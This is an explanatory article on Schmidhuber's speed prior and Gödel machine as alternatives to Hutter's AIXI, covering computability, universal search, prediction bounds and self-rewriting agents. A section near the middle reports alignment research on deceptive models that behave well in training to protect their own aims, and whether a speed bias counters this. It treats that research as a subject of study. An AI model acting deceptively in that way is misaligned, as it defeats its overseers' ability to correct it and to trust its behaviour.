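# Schmidhuber's speed prior and Gödel machine as alternatives to AIXI

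## AIXI and why it cannot be run (2000–2002)

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that acts as well as it can in a world it knows nothing about beforehand. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published it in 2000. It is a single formula for choosing actions, and no computer can evaluate it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland, later proposed ways around two parts of this problem. The speed prior (2002) is a rule for predicting data that gives little weight to explanations that take a long time to compute, so a computer can calculate the predictions. The Gödel machine (2003) is an agent that may rewrite any of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

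Hutter and Schmidhuber were colleagues. Hutter first set out AIXI in April 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He restated the theory that December in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000), written in Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, which also produced the refinements of the next few years. The theory is still used as a yardstick. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, puts "Universal AI" at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence.

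### Programs as hypotheses

AIXI is based on the universal machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation given the right program. A hypothesis about some data can then be defined exactly, as a program that prints the data. For the string 01010101, one such program prints 01 over and over, and so predicts that the next digit is 0. Another prints these eight digits and then only 1s. Both fit the data so far, but the second needs more instructions.

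In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed keeping every program that fits and weighting each by its length. Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of hitting on a particular program p, with |p| bits, is 2^(−|p|): one in 1,024 for ten bits, about one in a million for twenty. The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the chance that a program written this way prints something that starts with x:

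M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

Strictly, the sum cuts each program off at the bit where x is complete, to avoid double counting. The predicted probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1) divided by M(x).

This method predicts well. If a computable process generates the data and the shortest program for that process has K bits, the squared errors of the predictions add up to at most about 0.35 × K over the infinite future, plus a constant. For a 1,000-bit process that limit is about 350, and once the total reaches it, almost no further error is possible.

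According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the guarantee depends less on the preference for short programs than one might think, because it requires only that every computable hypothesis get some weight above zero. Program lengths also depend on the choice of universal machine, and the probabilities of any given string under two machines can differ by an arbitrarily large factor. This leaves room to weight programs differently.

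### AIXI's rule

An agent has to act as well as predict. In each cycle k it takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which contains an observation and a number, the reward rₖ. Its hypotheses are now programs q that take in the agent's actions and return percepts. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a rule that, in slightly simpler notation, reads:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^(−|q|)

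The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program q that outputs exactly the percepts e₁ to eₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ, and gives that possible history a weight, just as M does for strings. The bracket is the total reward the agent would collect from now until cycle m, the end of its life. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from cycle m, averaging over what the agent may perceive and picking the best action at each cycle. "Arg max" means that the agent takes the action with the highest resulting score.

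A toy case shows how AIXI weighs a program's length against the reward it predicts. One cycle remains, and two programs fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 13, so the first gets eight times the weight. The first program predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, while the second predicts 0 for left and 5 for right. Left scores 8 × 1 and right scores 1 × 5, so AIXI goes left. If the second program predicted a reward of 10 for going right, AIXI would go right.

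AIXI is optimal by construction in the sense that no policy earns more reward on average across environments with these weights. Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that every policy has this property, so it gives little reason to prefer AIXI.

No guarantee as strong as the one for prediction holds for agents, and Hutter uses two simple environments to explain why. In one, the first action determines whether the agent gets reward in every later cycle (heaven) or never again (hell), and the agent cannot know which action leads to which. Whatever it chooses, there is an environment in which that choice loses all later reward. In the other, exactly one of N possible actions gives reward, and any agent may have to try N − 1 wrong ones first. If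 it takes 20 bits to single out the right action, the agent may fail up to a million times, whereas a predictor would accumulate a squared error of about 7 on a source that takes 20 bits to describe. Hutter's claim that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible is therefore partly a proposal about what "intelligent" should mean.

### Why no computer can evaluate it

A computer can approximate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding a program's share to a running total whenever it prints x. The total only rises, and it approaches M(x), but the computer cannot determine how far it still has to rise. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print x on the next one or may loop for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell these cases apart.

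Any predictor that learns every computable sequence must itself be uncomputable. Sterkenburg retells Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument for this. Given any computable predictor, a computer can build a sequence by always choosing as the next digit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence.

Leike and Hutter (2015) apply the same argument to the agent in *On the Computability of AIXI*. If a computer could carry out AIXI's policy, there would be a computable environment that runs a copy of the policy, gives no reward while the agent does what the copy does, and gives a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first departs from it. This environment is one of AIXI's hypotheses, with some fixed weight w. As AIXI learns that following the copy brings no reward, the reward it expects from continuing falls below w. Departing has an expected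 reward of at least w, so AIXI would depart. But the copy follows the same policy and would make the same move, so AIXI cannot depart from it. This contradiction shows that no computer program can carry out AIXI's policy.

Some uncomputable quantities can still be approximated. A quantity is computable in the limit, or limit computable, if a program can keep giving provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one, though nobody can tell whether they have settled yet. In his April 2000 report, Hutter placed AIXI's actions in this class. Leike and Hutter found this classification too generous, for two reasons.

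The first problem is ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, their approximations may keep overtaking each other forever, so the provisional choice never settles. The solution is to accept any policy whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. The second problem concerns agents with an infinite future. Hutter's original definition counts only rewards in futures that never end. An agent choosing between a reward of 1, after which the world ends, and a tiny reward, after which the world continues forever without further reward, takes the tiny one. Leike and Hutter changed the definition so that every reward counts, which also makes the approximation easier.

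They measure the difficulty in levels. Level 1 is computable and level 2 is limit computable. Above level 2, even endless approximation fails without an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a program ever halts. The table gives the highest level each version can require.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite future, original definition | level 4 | level 3 |
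| Infinite future, revised definition | level 3 | level 2 |
| Finite lifetime | level 3 | level 2 |

Under the original definition of AIXI, even a near-optimal agent is not limit computable, at least for some choices of universal machine. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability (level 2 of the arithmetical hierarchy) as the least one should ask of any ideal agent, and Leike repeats this standard in a thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Under the revised definition of AIXI, an agent within ε of optimal meets it.

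Level 2 is still far from a working program. Sterkenburg observes that a predictor has to commit to an answer at some point. An agent likewise has to act, so someone must decide when to stop refining the answer. If that decision follows a computable rule, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

### Universal search

A search that cannot wait for every program to finish can still limit how long each one runs. In the 1970s, Leonid Levin found a good way to do this for problems whose solutions are quick to check. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes much more work than checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051. His method, universal search, runs all possible programs and checks whatever they print. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version that proceeds in phases. In phase i, each program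 p shorter than i bits gets 2^(i − |p|) steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets two. These allowances double in phase 11.

Suppose some program p solves the problem in T steps, including the time to check the solution. Universal search finds the solution in the phase where p's allowance of steps first reaches T, after roughly 2^|p| × T steps in total. Nobody has to know p in advance, but the search takes roughly 2^|p| times as long as running p alone. That factor is about a million for a 20-bit program and a million billion for a 50-bit program.

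The method fails for an agent in AIXI's position. Schmidhuber (2003) points out in *Gödel Machines* that the agent can test a policy directly only by following it for its whole life, so it can test only one.

### AIXI(t,l)

Hutter's computable version therefore replaces tests with proofs. It is limited to programs of at most l bits that need at most t steps per cycle. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the expected reward, and in each cycle the agent follows the program with the highest estimate. A worthless program could be chosen by printing an enormous number, so Hutter admits a program only if there is a proof that its estimate never exceeds its true expected reward under AIXI's weighting.

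A machine can check the proofs used here. A formal system consists of axioms, which are formulas accepted at the outset, and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. A proof is a list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or derived from earlier formulas by a rule. The procedure uses a third number, L, which is the length of the longest proof the agent will consider, and runs as follows.

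1. Write down every string of L bits and check whether it encodes a proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs for which it does.
2. Throw away those longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on the rest. A program that has not answered after t steps in a cycle gets an estimate of zero for that cycle.
4. Now begin to act. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history so far, take the action of the one with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and repeat.

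Hutter proved that the resulting agent is at least as good as any program within the limits t and l that has a proof, no longer than L bits, that it never overrates itself. "Good" here refers to a program's estimate of its own performance, so a program that acts brilliantly but cannot justify a high estimate loses to a mediocre one that can. A program that never overrates itself may also be excluded, because no proof of this exists or the shortest one is longer than L bits. Hutter also worries that the program chosen in one cycle may have to continue a plan that a different program began.

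The first three steps happen once and take on the order of L·2^L computation steps. For L = 100, that is about 1.3 × 10^32, which would take four million years on a computer doing a billion billion steps a second. In the 2003 version, Hutter allows L² steps for checking each proof, which raises the time to four hundred million years. A proof of 100 bits is about twelve characters of text, far too short to prove anything of interest, and every ten more bits multiply the time by more than a thousand.

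After that, each cycle takes on the order of t·2^l steps. With l = 50, there can be about 10^15 programs to run. If each is allowed a million steps, the same computer needs nineteen minutes for every action.

The phrase "of order" stands for O() notation, which computer scientists usually use to state running times. A running time is O(n) if it stays below some fixed multiple of n. The multiple can be any size, so 3n and 10^1000 × n are both O(n). The notation also leaves out fixed amounts of time. Over k cycles AIXI(t,l) takes time O(k), and so does a program that answers at once, because neither the four million years nor the factor 2^l depends on k. Hutter warns that the notation can be badly misleading, and notes that 10^42 counts as O(1).

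The warning comes from Hutter's paper on a related algorithm, HSEARCH, for well-defined problems such as multiplying matrices. HSEARCH spends a tenth of its time looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within a stated time bound, a tenth calculating those bounds, and the rest running the program with the lowest bound. For any such program, HSEARCH takes at most five times the proven bound, plus a constant multiple of the time needed to calculate that bound, plus another constant that doubles with each extra bit in the proof.

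### An agent outside its own world

Besides being incomputable, AIXI has a limit that more computing power would not remove. Its formula cannot represent a change in the agent itself. The maxima for later cycles represent choices made by AIXI's current rule. If an action would lead AIXI to choose by a different rule, better or worse, AIXI would score that action incorrectly, because it would calculate the consequences as though its rule would stay the same.

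The model behind the formula makes the same assumption. Hutter represents agent and environment as two machines that share one tape for actions and one for percepts, and each computes on a private tape that the other cannot reach. Any real agent runs on hardware that is part of the world and that the world can alter, and alignment researchers later examined what goes wrong when AIXI's code is part of its environment. AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and no program computes what AIXI does, so none of them accurately describes a world that contains AIXI.

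AIXI(t,l) is an ordinary program, so the list of possible worlds can include one that contains it. But its proof search and its rule for choosing a program stay as Hutter wrote them, even if they prove wasteful, and Schmidhuber objected to this rigidity.

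## The speed prior: preferring explanations that run fast (2002)

Schmidhuber's first alternative concerned prediction. The Solomonoff prior M weights a program by its length alone, so a ten-bit program counts the same whether it takes a second or a billion years to print the data. M therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber proposed a prior that takes running time into account, and he devoted a separate paper to it, *The Speed Prior* (2002).

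In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) reasons that if a machine generates the data, it presumably has limited computing resources. He therefore postulates that the total prior probability of all data that no method can compute within t steps should be at most inversely proportional to t. Data that take twice as long to compute should be about half as likely. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, he supports this by pointing out that most of the data on a personal computer took microseconds to generate, a few files took hours, and very few took days.

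Schmidhuber assumes more than Solomonoff did. Solomonoff required only that the probabilities of the data be computable, which allows real chance. Schmidhuber supposes that a program determines every digit, and he applies this to the whole universe. He infers that radioactive decay only looks random, that large-scale quantum computers will not work well, and that the probability of the universe lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^(−n). He defends the assumption by arguing that no physical evidence contradicts it. This is weak support, but most of the mathematics below does not depend on the assumption.

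### The FAST algorithm

Schmidhuber uses an algorithm called FAST to measure how hard data are to compute. Like universal search, FAST runs program p for 2^(i − |p|) steps in phase i, but it prints every output instead of testing for a solution. It produces any computable sequence as quickly as the fastest program for that sequence, up to a factor that does not grow with the number of digits.

Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so by the postulate it should get half the probability. Within a phase, programs have their usual weights:

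S_Fast(x) = Σ(i) 2^(−i) · Σ(p) 2^(−|p|)

The inner sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x in phase i. It approaches M(x) as i grows, but no computable rule gives a phase in which it reaches that value. Schmidhuber concludes that using M amounts to giving zero probability to every phase whose number a computer could work out.

He also describes S_Fast using coin tosses. A coin is tossed until it shows heads, and if that takes i tosses, the time budget is 2^i steps. A universal machine then runs until the budget runs out. Each time the machine reads a new program bit, another coin toss determines the bit and the budget is halved. S_Fast(x) is the probability that the output starts with x. Every run ends, but the average running time is infinite because each doubling of the initial budget only halves its probability.

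The game shows how much weight a single program gets. To run a program of |p| bits, the coin has to produce exactly those bits, which has probability 2^(−|p|). If the program needs t steps, the budget must still be t after |p| halvings, so it must start at 2^|p| × t or more. The probability of that is about 1 divided by 2^|p| × t. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the form that Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) use in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*:

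S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ(p) 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

Here t(p, x) is the time p takes to print x, and the two sides differ by at most a factor of two. Filan and colleagues also propose a variant that counts length only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ(p) 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

S_Kt satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate too. If no program prints x within t steps, every term in S_Kt(x) is divided by more than t. The weights 2^(−|p|) add up to at most 1, so all such strings together get at most 1/t.

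Under both priors, fast explanations eventually outweigh slow ones. Suppose one program prints the first n digits of a sequence within f(n) steps. As n grows, the combined share of probability from all programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) shrinks to zero, however many there are.

### Two programs for one string

Suppose two programs print the same string. Program A is short and slow, and program B is longer and fast.

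| | Program A | Program B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 bits | 20 bits | |
| Running time | 2^30 steps (about a billion) | 2^10 steps (about a thousand) | |
| Weight in M | 2^(−10) | 2^(−20) | A leads by 1,024 to 1 |
| Weight in S_Kt | 2^(−40) | 2^(−30) | B leads by 1,024 to 1 |
| Weight in S_Fast | 2^(−50) | 2^(−50) | tie |

Program A is ten bits shorter than program B, but B runs 2^20 times faster. In M, A's shorter length gives it 2^10 times as much weight as B. In S_Kt, which also accounts for speed, B gets 2^10 times as much weight as A. S_Fast counts length twice, so A's advantage in length grows to 2^20 and exactly cancels B's advantage in speed.

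FAST's schedule leads to the same tie. B finishes in phase 30 and A in phase 40, which gives B an advantage of 2^10. The weights within each phase give A the same advantage for its shorter length.

Despite its name, S_Fast favors short, slow programs over longer, faster ones more strongly than S_Kt does. A program that is one bit longer must run four times as fast to get the same weight under S_Fast, but only twice as fast under S_Kt.

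### How well the speed priors predict

Schmidhuber showed that if data come from a process that obeys his postulate, predicting with the speed prior incurs little more loss than predicting with the true probabilities. This holds even if the process is inefficient or runs on a different machine, but the result assumes the postulate is true.

Filan and colleagues do without it. They consider sequences whose first n digits some program can print in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of n such as n³. On these sequences, a predictor based on either prior makes a number of errors that grows at most logarithmically with n. The number of errors is at most −2 ln S(x), where S is the prior and x the sequence so far. This bound is about 1.4 × (2|p| + log₂ t) for S_Fast and about 1.4 × (|p| + log₂ t) for S_Kt.

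Suppose a sequence is generated by a 100-bit program that needs n³ steps for n digits. With S_Fast, the predictor makes at most about 360 errors in the first million digits and about 400 in the first billion. With S_Kt, the limits are about 220 and 260. With M, the limit would be about 140 however long the sequence. Taking running time into account therefore makes prediction less accurate, though not by much for sequences like this one.

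The two priors differ on random sequences. If a biased coin lands heads three times out of four, even someone who knows the bias will guess wrong a quarter of the time, so it is fair to compare a predictor with someone who knows the probabilities. Filan and colleagues prove that, over n digits, a predictor based on S_Kt makes on average at most on the order of √(n log n) more errors than this informed guesser, so the excess as a share of n shrinks to zero as n grows. The proof covers every random process whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time.

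The same proof fails for S_Fast because this prior counts program length twice. A program that prints one particular run of n fair coin tosses typically needs about n bits, since such a run has no pattern. The true probability of the run is 2^(−n), but the proof can guarantee only that S_Fast assigns it about 2^(−2n). This gap widens with every toss, so the resulting limit on errors grows in proportion to n and is too weak to guarantee anything.

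Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast lacks the guarantee, but they leave the question open. This doubt need not matter to someone who believes, as Schmidhuber does, that apparent noise comes from a short and fast program, but it gives anyone who models noise as chance a reason to prefer S_Kt.

### What "computable" costs

Unlike the running total for M, the one for S_Fast has a known limit on how much more it can grow, because all phases after phase k together add at most 2^(−k). A computer can run FAST until this limit is a small enough fraction of the total so far, then stop.

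Filan and colleagues show that roughly 2|x| phases are enough for a string x of |x| bits, but running them takes time exponential in |x|. For a patternless string of 50 bits, that means more than 2^100 steps, which would take 40,000 years on a computer doing a billion billion steps a second.

S_Kt takes far longer to compute than S_Fast. There may be 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits, with a combined weight of up to 1 before division by running time, and each needs at least k + 1 steps to read its bits. After k phases, the part of S_Kt still missing can therefore be about 1/k. The missing part of S_Fast is at most 2^(−k), because S_Fast counts length twice and so gives long programs less influence. Computing S_Kt may take about 2^|x| phases, each twice as long as the last, so the total time is doubly exponential. Even a patternless string of ten bits requires more than a thousand phases, and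 the thousandth alone takes over 2^1000 steps.

These are the times for one particular method, and a cleverer one might be faster. Filan and colleagues prove that no method computes either prior in polynomial time, even approximately. The proof adapts Putnam's argument about computable predictors:

1. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm approximates the prior.
2. Build a sequence by always choosing as the next digit the one that the algorithm rates less likely. If the two digits tie, choose 1.
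3. Each digit takes two evaluations of the algorithm, so a program can print this sequence in polynomial time.
4. A predictor that uses the algorithm, and guesses 0 in a tie, gets every digit wrong. It makes n errors in n digits.
5. But on a polynomial-time sequence it should make only logarithmically many errors. The algorithm therefore cannot exist.

As with M, a prior that predicts every sequence in some class of difficulty must itself lie outside that class.

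The lower bound shows only that some sequences are hard. On a sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, S_Fast also takes only polynomial time, while the method for S_Kt still takes exponential time. S_Fast is quick here because the program p that prints the sequence contributes 2^(−2|p|) divided by its running time, which makes the total large enough for FAST to stop early. Predicting the next digit also requires evaluating the continuation that does not happen, which raises the exponent of n in the running time by about four.

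The running time is polynomial in n, the number of digits, but it also contains the factor 2^(2|p|), which stays fixed as n grows. For a 50-bit program, this factor is 2^100, which gives the same 40,000 years.

In 1989, Vladimir Vovk found a universal predictor that runs in polynomial time, but its user must choose limits in advance on the running time of the processes it should learn and on how many bits of their programs it takes into account. Filan and colleagues point out that S_Kt needs no such choice. Recent work in complexity theory suggests that no predictor can be both this general and efficient.

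### Fast prediction would break cryptography

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying very large primes appears to be one example, and cryptography relies on such functions. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most cryptographers assume they do.

In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) survey what efficient universal prediction would imply. Their predictor observes the output of an unknown program, which may use random numbers, and must give nearly correct probabilities for what comes next at most points in the output. It counts as efficient only if its running time is polynomial in the unknown program's length, the program's running time and the length of the data. The existence of such an efficient predictor would imply that one-way functions do not exist.

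In outline, the reason is that cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key. Someone with the key can compute the function's values quickly, but without the key, no efficient test can distinguish them from coin tosses. The function and its key together form a short, fast program, so an efficient universal predictor would learn to guess the values. Its success would distinguish them from coin tosses, which contradicts the function's pseudorandomness.

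S_Fast would also learn to predict these values with few errors, but its running time includes the factor 2^(2|p|), and the key is part of p. With a 128-bit key, it would take at least 2^256 steps.

Goldberg and colleagues also describe a condition under which efficient prediction would be possible: there must be an efficient algorithm that can tell strings with a short, fast program from strings with no short program at all. They leave open exactly which assumption about cryptography or computation corresponds to this kind of prediction.

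*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) constructs a single simulator that approximates every random process a computer can run within a given polynomial time. Sampling complete sequences from it is easy, but prediction requires sampling continuations of a given sequence, which is hard if one-way functions exist.

Complete sequences are still useful for the easier task of predicting labels. Suppose each item in the data has a yes-or-no label determined by an unknown rule from a sufficiently simple class. Voitovych and colleagues give one algorithm that learns to predict the labels under all of these processes, without knowing which one produces the items. Its error rate tends to zero, provided it has a subroutine that finds a rule to fit labelled examples. A learner may therefore predict the labels well even when it cannot efficiently predict the next item.

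### "Speed prior" in AI alignment

Alignment researchers often use "speed prior" to mean a bias in training towards neural networks that compute less. Schmidhuber's prior assigns weights to explanations of data, whereas this bias affects which network results from training. Researchers hope the bias will help avoid deceptive models, which have aims of their own and behave well in training only to keep those aims from being changed.

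*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that a deceptive model must repeatedly work out why it should cooperate and what its trainers want. An honest model can start on the task at once, so a penalty on computing time favours it.

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews one reply, that the fastest model may itself search for programs that solve its tasks. The quickest search may find simple programs, which may be deceptive. A bias towards speed could also hurt performance, because fast programs tend to take shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar data. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger adds that networks just large enough to fit their training data generalise especially badly.

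In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith roughly estimates that a deceptive model might use ten of its 10,000 consecutive steps, or 0.1% of its computation, to decide to play along with training. Storing an honest goal might take 0.0001% of a model's parameters. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a deceptive model more than its simpler goal helps, but thinks both effects could easily be too small to matter given the randomness of training.

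## The Gödel machine: an agent that rewrites itself after a proof (2003–2009)

A speed prior changes how an agent predicts, but the agent's program stays fixed, as in AIXI(t,l). Schmidhuber's second alternative, the Gödel machine, has no fixed software. He published the design in September 2003 and restated it in a journal article, *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009), but nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves, because the machine's proofs are likewise about the machine itself.

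### Solver, searcher and utility

The machine runs for T time steps and carries out one elementary operation in each. Its state s is a string of bits that includes a clock, the latest input, the latest output and the software, p. At the start, p has two parts that share the computing time. The initial problem solver, e(1), interacts with the environment and can be any learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of p and a proof that the rewrite is useful.

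A utility function u defines "useful". Schmidhuber's standard choice, in slightly simpler notation, is:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each step, and E is the expected value under the machine's assumptions about the environment. The utility is thus the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life. This takes computing time into account because the clock keeps running while the machine searches. If it searches for an hour without success, it loses the reward it could have gained in that hour. Users can choose a different utility function, such as worst-case reward, as long as they can write it as a formula.

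### Axioms that describe the machine itself

The proof searcher starts from axioms stored in p. They describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the state. One axiom might be that the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps;
- rewards and costs, for example that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1;
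- the environment, as far as anyone knows how it reacts to the machine's outputs;
- the contents of memory at step 1, including p;
- the utility function;
- ordinary mathematics, including arithmetic and probability theory.

The fourth item looks circular. If p has to contain a full description of p, that description would seem to need another description inside it, and so on without end. Schmidhuber answers that a program can contain a procedure that prints the whole program. An English instruction can do the same:

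Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, although the quoted part is only half of it. A program can use the same trick by running a passage as code and also copying it as text. The axioms can therefore specify every bit of p at step 1 without an endless series of copies.

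### How the machine searches for proofs

AIXI(t,l) checks whether each string of L bits is a proof. A Gödel machine instead runs programs that write proofs. Schmidhuber calls these programs proof techniques. A technique can add an axiom to the current proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or delete a line to free memory. No instruction can add an invalid line, so the finished proof needs no separate check. Another instruction marks a piece of code as the candidate rewrite, called switchprog.

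A technique can also read part of the machine's memory and add what it finds as a theorem, such as "bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555". This lets proofs use inputs from the environment and the results of earlier computations, which helps because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. The machine does not create theorems from parts of memory that change when they are read.

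The searcher divides its time much as universal search does. Each technique w has a probability P(w), which is higher for shorter techniques, and in phase i it runs for 2^i × P(w) steps. Suppose the programming language has 32 instructions and a technique consists of five. Its probability is 32^(−5), about one in 34 million, so the search takes on the order of a hundred million times as long as running this technique alone. This slowdown is large, but it does not depend on the length of the proof. If the proof is 1,000 bits long, a search through all strings of that length would have 2^1000 candidates to check.

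If a rewrite leaves the searcher in place, the searcher can learn from its success by spending half its time on techniques that build on the last successful one and the other half on new ones.

### The target theorem

The machine may switch to new software only after proving a target theorem. Its memory contains a bit called switchbit, which is 0 at first. The target theorem compares the two possible values of this bit at a step t₁ in the near future:

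u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

In words, running switchprog at step t₁ has higher expected utility than continuing with p, which would keep searching for other rewrites. The theorem refers to a future step because checking and switching take time. If too little time remains before t₁, the machine does not switch. Otherwise it sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ and runs switchprog, which can overwrite any part of p, including the proof searcher and the utility function.

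A proof only has to establish which side is larger, without calculating either one. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes a moment to install, it may be easy to prove that the time saved over a long lifetime exceeds the time spent installing it.

Schmidhuber also imagines a far more ambitious rewrite, in which a machine with a lifetime of 100 years spends the first ten building faster hardware for itself. If it earns no reward during those ten years, the new hardware must raise its yearly reward by more than a ninth for it to come out ahead. The machine would need to prove that the hardware would do this before it began building.

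### The global optimality theorem

According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, whenever the machine has proved a target theorem, running the current switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another switchprog. This addresses the concern that a machine that accepts the first improvement it can prove might settle for a mediocre one. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them, and holds for any utility function that a formula can express.

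The proof compares the machine's two options at step t₁, switching and continuing to search. The right-hand side of the target theorem is the value of continuing, so it already counts every rewrite the searcher would find later, along with all the consequences. If continuing were better, the theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 per step. Rewrite A would raise this to 2 by deleting the proof searcher and using its computing time for something else. If the searcher would need another 100 steps to find rewrite B, which earns 3 per step, waiting yields 100 + 2,700 = 2,800, while switching to A yields 2,000, so the target theorem for A is false. If finding B would take 800 steps, waiting yields only 800 + 600 = 1,400, and A is the right choice even though B is the better program. In *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's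 history and prospects, Schmidhuber states more generally that a rewrite can be globally optimal even if it destroys the proof searcher.

The left-hand side of the target theorem likewise includes everything the new software will do, including its own later rewrites. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine doesn't need a second system to improve its method of improvement, or further systems to improve that one. But a proof must establish how the new software will behave when it relies on its own proofs, and alignment researchers later found that a theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes this difficult.

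"Optimal" here is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial proof searcher. If the searcher is so slow that it would find nothing better for years, even a small improvement is optimal. The theorem also guarantees nothing about a machine that never proves a target theorem and so keeps running its initial solver, however bad that solver is.

The consistency assumption matters because every statement follows from contradictory axioms, so a machine with such axioms could prove a target theorem for any rewrite, including a disastrous one. But consistency alone does not justify the last step of the proof, because consistent axioms can still be false, for instance if they describe a reward that the environment never gives. The machine could then prove a false target theorem. To rule this out, everything the axioms imply about the two options must be true.

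### The lever

Schmidhuber gives an example in which it is easy to prove that a rewrite is useful. The machine starts with AIXI(t,l) as its problem solver, which earns no reward during its long setup phase. The environment contains a lever that gives a reward at every press, and an axiom describes this.

Suppose pressing the lever takes one step and earns 1, and nothing else earns anything. A machine that switches at step t₁ to a program that only presses the lever earns about T − t₁ over its remaining life. A machine that does not switch earns nothing until the setup ends or a later rewrite makes it start pressing. After that it earns at most 1 per step, so it can never make up for the delay. This proves the target theorem. The proof doesn't depend on what the searcher would find later, because no discovery could earn more than 1 per step.

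With proofs of up to 100 bits, the setup takes about 10^32 steps. A machine that runs for 10^18 steps would stop before it first pressed the lever. Although this delay is only a constant in O() notation, it lowers the machine's utility by a lifetime's reward.

Schmidhuber deliberately chose an easy example. The axiom about the lever supplies information that AIXI(t,l) would have to learn, so the example shows the value of prior knowledge as well as self-rewriting. The rewrite may also delete everything except the code for pressing the lever. Schmidhuber accepts this, remarking that in some uninteresting environments a machine maximises its reward by becoming dumb.

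### Comparison with AIXI and AIXI(t,l)

| | AIXI | AIXI(t,l) | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | unlimited in every cycle | on the order of L·2^L steps for setup, then t·2^l per cycle | one elementary operation per time step |
| Proof search | none | fixed, and finished before the agent acts | runs while the agent acts, and can change |
| Constant factors | irrelevant, as computation is free | permanent | removable if the machine proves that this pays |
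| Utility | expected total reward | expected total reward | any function that a formula can express |
| Assumptions about the environment | a mixture of all computable environments | the same mixture | any that axioms can express |
| Guarantee | highest expected reward under its weighting | at least as good as any program within its limits that has a short enough proof | each rewrite beats continuing to search |

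The third row is the main point of *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, a short version of the theory. Schmidhuber writes there that the constant slowdowns of Hutter's algorithms are typically far greater than 10^1000. AIXI(t,l) cannot reduce them, because its guarantee depends on a fixed division of time among fixed parts. A Gödel machine also has to prove only what affects its own utility, whereas HSEARCH, Hutter's algorithm for well-defined problems, looks for programs that are provably correct for every possible input, even when the user cares about only one.

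A Gödel machine is more flexible in what it can assume about its environment than AIXI(t,l), which requires probabilities that a program can approximate. Physicists often describe the world with real numbers, most of which no computer can calculate, but their theories and proofs are finite strings of symbols. Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine could reason from such theories in the same way.

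AIXI(t,l) has the stronger performance guarantee because it matches a whole class of programs, whereas the global optimality theorem compares a Gödel machine only with itself. A Gödel machine can combine the two approaches by using AIXI(t,l) as its initial solver, but AIXI(t,l) must then share computing time with the proof searcher.

### The speed prior as an axiom

The axioms about the environment can range from allowing every computable probability distribution, as AIXI does, to specifying exactly what will happen. The speed prior lies between these two extremes.

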